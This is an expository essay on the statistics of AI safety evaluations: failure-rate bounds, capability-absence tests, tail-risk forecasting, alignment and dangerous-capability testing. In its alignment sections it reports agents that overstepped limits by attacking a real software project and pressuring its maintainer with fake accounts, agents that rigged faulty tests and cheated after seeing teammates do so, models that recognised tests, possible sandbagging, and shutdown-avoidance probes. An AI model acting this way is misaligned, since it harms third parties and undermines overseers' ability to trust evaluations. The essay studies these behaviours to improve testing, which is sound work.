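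A clean result is stronger evidence against a high failure rate than against a low one. Kaur calculates that a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 520 prompts in a benchmark only 0.5% of the time. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would do so 59% of the time, so a clean result is little evidence against a rate that low.

The usual error bar is uninformative when a model passes every test. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, of Anthropic, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For right-or-wrong answers with an average score s, it is √(s(1 − s)/n). If a model passes all 20 tests in a sample, s is 1 and the error bar has no width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to pass every other test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the method is also unreliable in less extreme cases. In their simulated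 tests of 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% after 20 passes in 20 tests.

Asking a model the same questions again is less useful than asking new ones. Miller divides the uncertainty in a score into chance in which questions were selected and chance in how the model answered them. Repetition reduces only the chance in the answers. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, even endless repetition removes only two-thirds of the variance. Lowering the temperature so that the model always gives the same answer can make the estimate worse, because a question the model would otherwise get right 60% of the time then counts as always right.

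Reports don't always make clear what they are counting. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. The failure rate per response therefore cannot be calculated, though it would be more useful because responses are what users receive.

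### When prompts come in families

The bound assumes independent trials, but testers often write prompts in families, such as variants of one seed. If failures within a family tend to occur together, a second prompt partly repeats what the first has shown. For families of size m with an intraclass correlation of ρ, n prompts are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the 12 best models on Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. At those values, 400 prompts in families of four provide about as much information as 315 to 250 independent prompts. If the model passed all 400, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.95% to 1.2%, rather than the 0.75% for 400 independent prompts.

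Kaur warns that using this "effective" number in the zero-failure formula is only a rough method, because the correction was designed for variances. In this example, the rough method is a little too cautious, since a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between families, gives bounds of 0.85% and 0.98%.

If a test produces no failures, the tester can't estimate the correlation ρ from it and has to use other data, in which ρ varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between mathematics problems made from the same GSM-Symbolic template, using a small model. For coding tasks from the same software project in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the typical correlation was about 0.04.

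When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between draws, compared with 9.2 points for ten problems from each of ten templates. By the formula above, the 100 problems in the second sample were equivalent to 13 independent ones. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score 51% of the time. The correlation between problems from the same template was high partly because Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the chance variation between runs.

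Results from earlier models can help in planning such a test. Qiu used ten published sets of SWE-bench results to predict how much a score would vary if the tasks came from only a few projects. The prediction was within 3% of the typical value for 119 other systems, except when all the tasks came from a single project. Some individual systems differed considerably from that value.

When failures within a family of prompts are only weakly correlated, each prompt is better evidence about the model's average failure rate but worse evidence about the other prompts in its family. Suppose a test has 400 prompts in families of four. If the correlation, ρ, were 1, one prompt would settle the result for its whole family, but the 400 prompts would give only as much information about the average as 100 independent ones. If ρ were 0, all 400 would count in full towards the average, but passing one would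 show nothing about the other three in its family. The inference from known errors therefore works best when ρ is close to 1. A tester who wants only the average should write one prompt for each of 400 families.

### Concluding that a capability is absent

A dangerous-capability evaluation can use the same arithmetic by counting the model's successes instead of its failures. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) sets this out as a formal test. The tester chooses a threshold p₀ and assumes that the model succeeds at least that often. If so few successes in n trials would be improbable under that assumption, the tester concludes that the true rate is below p₀.

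With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly clearing the model, 299 trials without a success are enough to clear it. No result from 20 trials could do so, because even zero successes cannot rule out success rates of up to 14%.

The test also needs a good chance of clearing a model that deserves it, which statisticians call power. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time is well below the 1% threshold, but it has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and so failing the test. If the tester runs 473 trials and allows one success, the power rises from 74% to 92%, and the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold is still 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

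Testing for several capabilities raises the risk of wrongly clearing a model. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold on 20 unrelated capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. The chance that at least one test does so is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that the paper derives, divides the 5% among the 20 tests, so each test needs 597 clean trials instead of 299.

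Because trials can be expensive, testers may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but doing this informally is dangerous. If a tester discards every run of 299 trials that contains a success and starts again, a model with a 1% success rate has a better than even chance of producing a run with no successes within 14 attempts.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The tester chooses two success rates, say 1% and 0.1%, and after each trial updates a ratio that measures how much better the lower rate explains the results so far. The ratio starts at 1. Each trial without a success multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. If the ratio reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that the rate is below 1%. The risk of wrongly reaching that conclusion is at most one in 20, however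 often the tester checks the results.

In this example, the tester can stop after 332 trials without a success, compared with 473 trials in the fixed test that allows one success. If a success occurred, the tester would need about 254 more trials without one to offset it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. *CELEUS* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for tests that select the most informative items from a pool, keeping the risk of a false rejection below the chosen limit at every round.

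### What the bound leaves out

All these bounds apply to the distribution of situations the tester sampled from. Kaur points out that a clean test places no limit on a model's failure rate in use if the model fails only in situations that are common in use but almost absent from the test. The tester needs an assumption about how the situations in the test relate to those in use. For example, if no kind of situation is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. Three hundred clean trials would then give a bound of 10% instead of 1%.

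Current benchmarks probably need some correction of this kind. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still be close to what real attackers write.

An average can also hide a very bad worst case, as it did for the child who scored 95% but missed every sum that required borrowing across a zero. A model with a 1% failure rate might fail every time on one topic that makes up 1% of requests, and a user who works on that topic would see only failures.

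A tester can look for such topics on purpose, but the results then no longer estimate the average. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) instead use this kind of search to test whether some sizeable group of inputs has a success rate below a chosen threshold, and whether the auditor's own strategy would eventually find such a group. Their sequential tests remain valid when the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results, and sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations.

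Finding a bad group proves that the model is not robust, but passing the audit shows only that this auditor's strategy found no such group, unless the strategy is good enough to find any that exists. Even then, the guarantee does not cover groups smaller than a size fixed in advance, and an attacker may need only one unusual prompt.

Kaur shows how much evidence a failed search provides when the tester knows how well the search works. Suppose a red-teaming campaign, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. To measure the 90%, testers must try the campaign on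 a model known to be unsafe, which laboratories seldom report doing. A campaign of 100 prompts also counts as only one trial, because each prompt builds on the previous answers.

Users can also search for harmful answers, sometimes just by asking again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Ordinary rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who tests each request once can therefore miss harmful answers that users would get by asking repeatedly.

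A model that fails a capability test may later succeed with further training or better tools. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) likewise treats the highest level of danger found in testing as a lower bound on the true level. The formal test for absence can still show that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time with a particular set of prompts and tools, but that figure may not hold for other prompts or tools.

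Tests fail to represent use most directly when the model responds to being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the trials it fails to recognise are informative. If it passes all 3,000 trials but recognises 90% of them as tests, only 300 are informative, and the bound on its failure rate in situations that don't look like tests is about 1% rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 informative trials would give. If it recognises every trial, there is no bound. The tester seldom knows how many trials the model recognised.

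### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

Some prompts come much closer to causing a failure than others, but a test that records only whether each answer was harmful does not capture these differences. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, uses them to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

The researchers first measure each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities tends to grow with the number of queries, and the researchers estimate how fast using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, this score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number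 of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

In practice, this means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each step:

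| Number of queries | Exponent | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures, but could still predict that a much larger deployment would include queries with a substantial chance of causing a failure.

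To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the probability, the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

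Some of the forecasts were very far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of the same forecasts were off by no more than one order, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small, but a developer who has to decide whether a failure will happen once a year or every day needs more precise forecasts.

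In most of these tests, the target was one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. A model can give away the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. Using multiple-choice questions, the researchers also forecast how likely a model would be to choose options such as avoiding shutdown under the riskiest of many system prompts (standing instructions from developers). The predicted probability was off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose such an option.

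The method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may use a model in new ways. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models receive billions of queries. The line also depends on only ten queries, so it can change considerably between samples.

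Very small elicitation probabilities are hard to measure directly, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses takes tens of thousands of samples to measure. Angell and colleagues use 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a version of the model that they have altered to misbehave more often, then weighting each response by how probable it was under the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to events as rare as one in a billion, though only on small models and for events whose true probability could be verified. Both methods require access to the model's weights, and both estimate the risk only for prompts the tester already has.

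## Small tests of alignment

A run of clean trials puts an upper limit on how often a model is likely to fail in situations like those tested. Developers usually want to draw a broader conclusion from an alignment evaluation, for example that a model that accepted shutdown in simulated offices will also accept it in a hospital or a bank. This conclusion assumes that the model has a disposition, a stable tendency that produced the good conduct in the test and will produce it elsewhere.

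Psychologists have found that human honesty depends heavily on the situation, although people judge one another by small tests. An employer who hears that an applicant was honest with the cash in one shop, for example, will trust her with the till in another. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, for example by letting them mark their own tests. Many children who cheated in one setting were honest in another, and the correlation between two such tests averaged only about 0.23. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that questionnaire scores for a trait seldom correlated above 0.30 with what people did in a given situation.

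Other psychologists replied that averages over many situations are much more stable than single acts. If single tests correlate with one another at 0.23, a child's total over nine tests will correlate at about 0.73 with the total over nine others, but at only about 0.41 with the result of one new test. Even a fairly long test of honesty therefore predicts a child's average much better than what the child will do on a particular occasion, and an alignment evaluation often has to rule out a single disastrous act.

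### Asking models about themselves

The quickest way to look for a disposition in a model is to ask the model about it. Researchers have given models many human personality questionnaires, but the answers predict little about how the models behave. This may be because the questions lack measurement invariance, meaning that the same answer indicates something different in a model than in a person.

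*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 new questions about habits that differ between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times.

The questionnaire did very well on most of the usual internal checks. The answers fell into the same five traits in both halves of the data, namely responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. When Contreras left out each developer's models in turn, at least 90% of the questions stayed with their original trait, although verbosity changed a good deal without OpenAI's four models. Changing the form of the questions made much more difference. Contreras asked about the same tendencies directly and through short scenarios with four options, and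 the two forms ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). A developer looking for the most cautious model could therefore pick a different one depending on which form they used.

The models then answered 20 everyday prompts, five times each. A panel of three language models rated all 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The human and panel ratings agreed moderately well (0.51), but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. For guardedness, the trait closest to safety, the correlation was −0.14, although people rated this trait more consistently than any other. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

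The sample of 25 models was small, and the human ratings were so noisy that even perfect self-knowledge could not have produced correlations above 0.55 to 0.78. But correcting for the noise raises the average correlation only to about 0.15. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40 before the correction and 0.71 after it, so models may describe some of their habits fairly accurately. A more serious limit for safety purposes is that none of the 20 prompts tempted a model to do real harm, so the study can't show whether a model's statements about sabotage or deception would predict what it does.

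### Answering about a situation and acting in it

Many safety benchmarks describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model would behave. An agent is a model that software connects to tools, memory and a stream of incoming information, so that its outputs lead to actions.

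In one example, a model reads in a questionnaire that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it will. An agent in the same position would see a chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a new version and a folder of deployment files. It would have to notice for itself that the email concerned its own replacement and that copying was possible. It could also do many things besides answer yes or no, and each action would change what it saw next. To apply the questionnaire's result to the agent, a tester has to assume that the bare model's answers also hold for the agent, and that conduct in one real situation predicts conduct in another.

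These differences do not prove that a model's conduct will differ from its answers. The same network produces both, and an answer that the model would copy itself is a useful warning whether or not it would do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that it is an open empirical question whether answers carry over to agents. To settle it for a particular model, a tester would have to ask the model about a situation and also let it act in that situation.

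In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave several models a computer-security challenge with internet access switched on and some safeguards switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). At a rate of nine in 43, a tester who ran the challenge only five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action.

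Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

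After about four of the additions, which gave evidence of harm, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still continued the attack in all 25 replays that contained all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 replays, though that failure rate would still be alarming in real use.

Every replay began from the most serious run, at a point where the model had already prepared the attack, so the 25 out of 25 does not measure the model's general rate of misconduct. The gap between what models said and what they did also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison said yes and still often attacked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.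 People also do things that they call wrong when asked, so the gap is not unique to models. But if Mythos 5 had been interviewed about this situation, it would have given a reassuring answer that poorly predicted its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, the model noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect, on indirect evidence, that training had rewarded whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. If they are right, testers can look for this kind of reasoning in tasks that the model can finish only by breaking a limit.

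### Agents that see others cheat

An agent's behavior can also change when it is around other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents received programming problems. One of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to get past a test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Most of the 20,111 sessions used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

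When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated.

The rise could have two causes, because the record shows agents both that cheating gets through and how to do it. Both seem to matter. Among single agents, showing a working cheat from an unnamed source raised cheating from 7% to 20%. Telling them that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, without showing a cheat, raised it from 6% to 44%. So part of the 94% comes from agents learning a method, and a change in willingness may account for less of the rise than the headline figure suggests.

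Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

The experiments had no human participants, but Vaid started from research showing that people break rules more often when they see that others have done so. This known human weakness helped to predict a weakness in models and made a very short test possible. A single session with an accepted cheat in the record had about a 94% chance of exposing gpt-5.6-luna, whereas a tester who ran the model alone would need about 40 sessions for the same chance of seeing one cheat. Nobody would have known to include the record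 without a reason to suspect that it would affect the model.

### How much reassurance developers can draw

Developers have had the same difficulty with their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during security tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a security challenge that the model cannot solve within the rules.

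Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's conduct across most contexts, from misalignment that depends on the context. A short test with a few varied scenarios could reveal the pervasive kind, but it would reveal the context-dependent kind only if a scenario included a context that triggers it. Anthropic argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

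METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought it more likely than not that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

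The review assesses an argument and adds no measurements. It is relatively lightweight, by its own description, and is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. If this assessment is right, tests of the models' conduct contributed little to the reassuring conclusion, which will no longer hold as the models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers the problem general. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the models to game them.

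### Scenarios written by a program

If a few scenarios are not enough, a developer can have a language model write hundreds. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes how AISI used scenario tests to look for sabotage by coding assistants inside an AI company. The tests found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models. That result does not conflict with the July incident, which involved newer models and a different temptation, but it gave no warning of the incident.

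After the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated pipeline to produce 100 security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. Another model played the environment, so nothing reached the real internet. They counted how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the written reasoning of models that held back:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
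|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
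| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The large number of runs showed that the July incident was not a freak event, since six of the eight models attempted the same kind of attack at least once. It also distinguished models that five or ten runs could easily have confused, such as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs stopped early when they reached a length limit.

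The two zeros are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared attacks and held back mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. Its 500 runs without an attempted delivery are weak evidence of what it would do if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reasons for holding back, but it often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

Models can recognise tests, and this can distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks the victims are simulated may attack more readily than it would in real use, and one that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to apply to real use. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The later Claude models attacked much less, but they also considered this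 possibility far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic found in its own investigation that biased reasoning had declined from model to model, and it offers some evidence that changes in training were the cause. Test recognition and changes in training could each explain part of the improvement, and the attack rates alone are not enough to separate them.

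The 300 clean runs of Opus 5.5 also covered only 100 scenarios. If runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, the 300 runs count for little more than 100, and the upper bound on the model's failure rate rises from 1% to about 3%. All 100 scenarios were security challenges, and the researchers say they have no evidence about how far the findings apply to other work. For instance, the scenarios would have revealed what Vaid found only if the pipeline had happened to include a teammate whose cheating had succeeded.

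A program that writes scenarios is limited to what its designers asked for and what its language model generates, so it will produce many versions of a known danger but may never produce an unfamiliar one. The grading can share these blind spots. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, used Claude Opus 5 both to play the environment and to classify the results. Contreras found a sign of this problem on responsiveness, where the panel of language models agreed with the models' self-descriptions (0.53) much more than people did (0.18), though with only 25 models the difference was barely significant. Having people read a random sample of the transcripts would help catch errors that the automated graders share.

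Another way to widen the range is to start from records of what models have done. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases like its four incidents. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed, rating only the same four incidents as severe. But the transcripts came largely from tests and training, not from customers' use. The reviewer can also miss incidents. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's routine monitoring would probably have missed one of the four, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Scenarios based on customers' work would be closer to a random sample of real use, but they would still leave out situations that arise only when people give a model new tools or powers.

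## Small tests of dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do. Testers often interpret the results as they would a person's. If a model passes an exam written for professional virologists, they conclude that it could probably give someone real help with virology, which is an upward inference from the test to something harder. If a model can't navigate a small practice network, they conclude that it couldn't break into a well-defended one. This is a downward inference, which assumes that a model can't do the whole task if it fails a step that people must master first.

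Unfamiliar error patterns weaken both the inference that a model is dangerous because it passes a test and the inference that it is safe because it fails one. People who pass a virology exam have usually also spent years in a laboratory, so the exam is evidence of skills it doesn't test. A model can give the right answers without having those skills. The tester then overestimates the danger, and the developer may delay a harmless release or pay for safeguards it didn't need. A model can also fail an easier task but still be able to do the harmful one, and the developer may then release it on the strength of that failure.

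### Abilities that arrive out of order

Inferring that a model will fail a harder task because it failed an easier one assumes that models acquire abilities in the same order as people. A child who cannot subtract will not manage long division, because long division involves subtraction and schools teach subtraction first. Some steps are necessary for any learner, but many only reflect the order in which people usually learn.

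Leading models have not followed that route. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems. It also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday use of a computer. Nearly every mathematician who could solve the FrontierMath problems can also fill in a web form. Someone who saw only the computer tasks and treated the model like a person would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

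Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any test, that a test-taker can do a certain harmful task. If 2% of people who can do the task would fail a preliminary step, compared with 60% of those who can't, a person's failure lowers the chance from 20% to under 1%. If 30% of models that can do the task would fail the step, compared with 60% of those that can't, a model's failure lowers the chance only to 11%.

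Passing an exam is also weaker evidence of dangerous capability in a model than in a person. Suppose 95% of the people and models that could give real help would pass an expert exam, but so would 5% of other people and 40% of other models. If the chance that a test-taker could give real help was 20% before the exam, a pass raises it to 83% for a person and 37% for a model. A 37% chance is too low to conclude that the model is dangerous, but high enough to justify further tests. Human exams can therefore still help identify models that need more testing, as long as nobody treats a low score as proof that a model is safe.

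### Why a success counts for more than a failure

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* makes the same distinction between success and failure. If a model exploits a security flaw in a test, it can do at least that much, however odd its other mistakes. If it fails, the cause may be the prompt or the software around the model. The paper's example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of security flaws in an early benchmark. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

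An attacker who has no better tools can simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

A tester who made 20 attempts at the same task would see no successes 36% of the time. The tester could then report that the model had failed, even though the attacker would probably succeed.

Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can recognise a success. An attacker trying to break into a system can often tell whether an attempt worked by whether they got access. Advice from a model on a long laboratory procedure might take weeks to try out. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, an attacker who must choose one of 50 without knowing which is right still has only a 5% chance of success. Failed attempts may also cost money or alert the defenders.

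The attempts may not be independent either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed repeated runs of 26 models on software tasks. About 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures if the runs had been independent and had the success rates predicted by their baseline statistical model, but 83% were. In the extreme case, a model with a 5% average success rate always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, so 50 attempts at a randomly chosen task would have only a 5% chance of producing a success. An attacker free to choose the target would then do better to switch tasks than to repeat one.

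*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a model's failure on a test sets no upper limit on what the model can do, with one exception. Testers can in principle judge the risk of people misusing an existing model if they are better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of it, for example because they have a version without safety training or can train the model specifically for the task. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. The advantage also doesn't help if a misaligned model deliberately underperforms in the test and later uses abilities that the testers never drew out.

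The exception seems important in practice, since most developers keep their best models' weights private. A failure after a month's work by skilled people with special access is much better evidence that a model lacks an ability than a failure on 20 standard prompts, though neither proves it.

### Difficulty measured in human time

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put models' abilities on a human scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The horizon doesn't depend on how long the model takes.

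To find the human time, METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four attempts per task, and averages the times of those who succeed (it uses the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person). It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the original method assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

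Here α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. This is item response theory with human time replacing estimated difficulty. The chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration. Its chances are then:

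| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

The model fails one in twelve 15-minute tasks but sometimes finishes work that would take a person more than a week. If attempts were independent and easy to check, it would have a 90% chance of completing a 64-hour task at least once in 27 tries. A four-hour horizon therefore does not rule out the model completing a harmful 64-hour project.

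In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. On METR's largely software tasks, horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

### How well human time orders tasks for models

A tester can use a time horizon to infer which tasks a model can do, but only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on METR's 228 earlier software tasks by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and comparing it with the time the task takes people.

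Over the whole range, human time was a good predictor of difficulty. The suggested standard is that it should account for at least half of the variation in difficulty. If both measures are roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale of time, a predictor that just meets this standard ranks two randomly chosen tasks correctly about three times in four. The ranking is more reliable when the tasks differ greatly in length. But if human time is a poor predictor for a particular dangerous ability, AI could acquire that ability well before we would expect from its time horizon.

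Among tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were almost no harder for models than shorter ones. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows the two as equal steps. Most leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between length and difficulty may not be steady for tasks longer than those METR had, and could flatten again.

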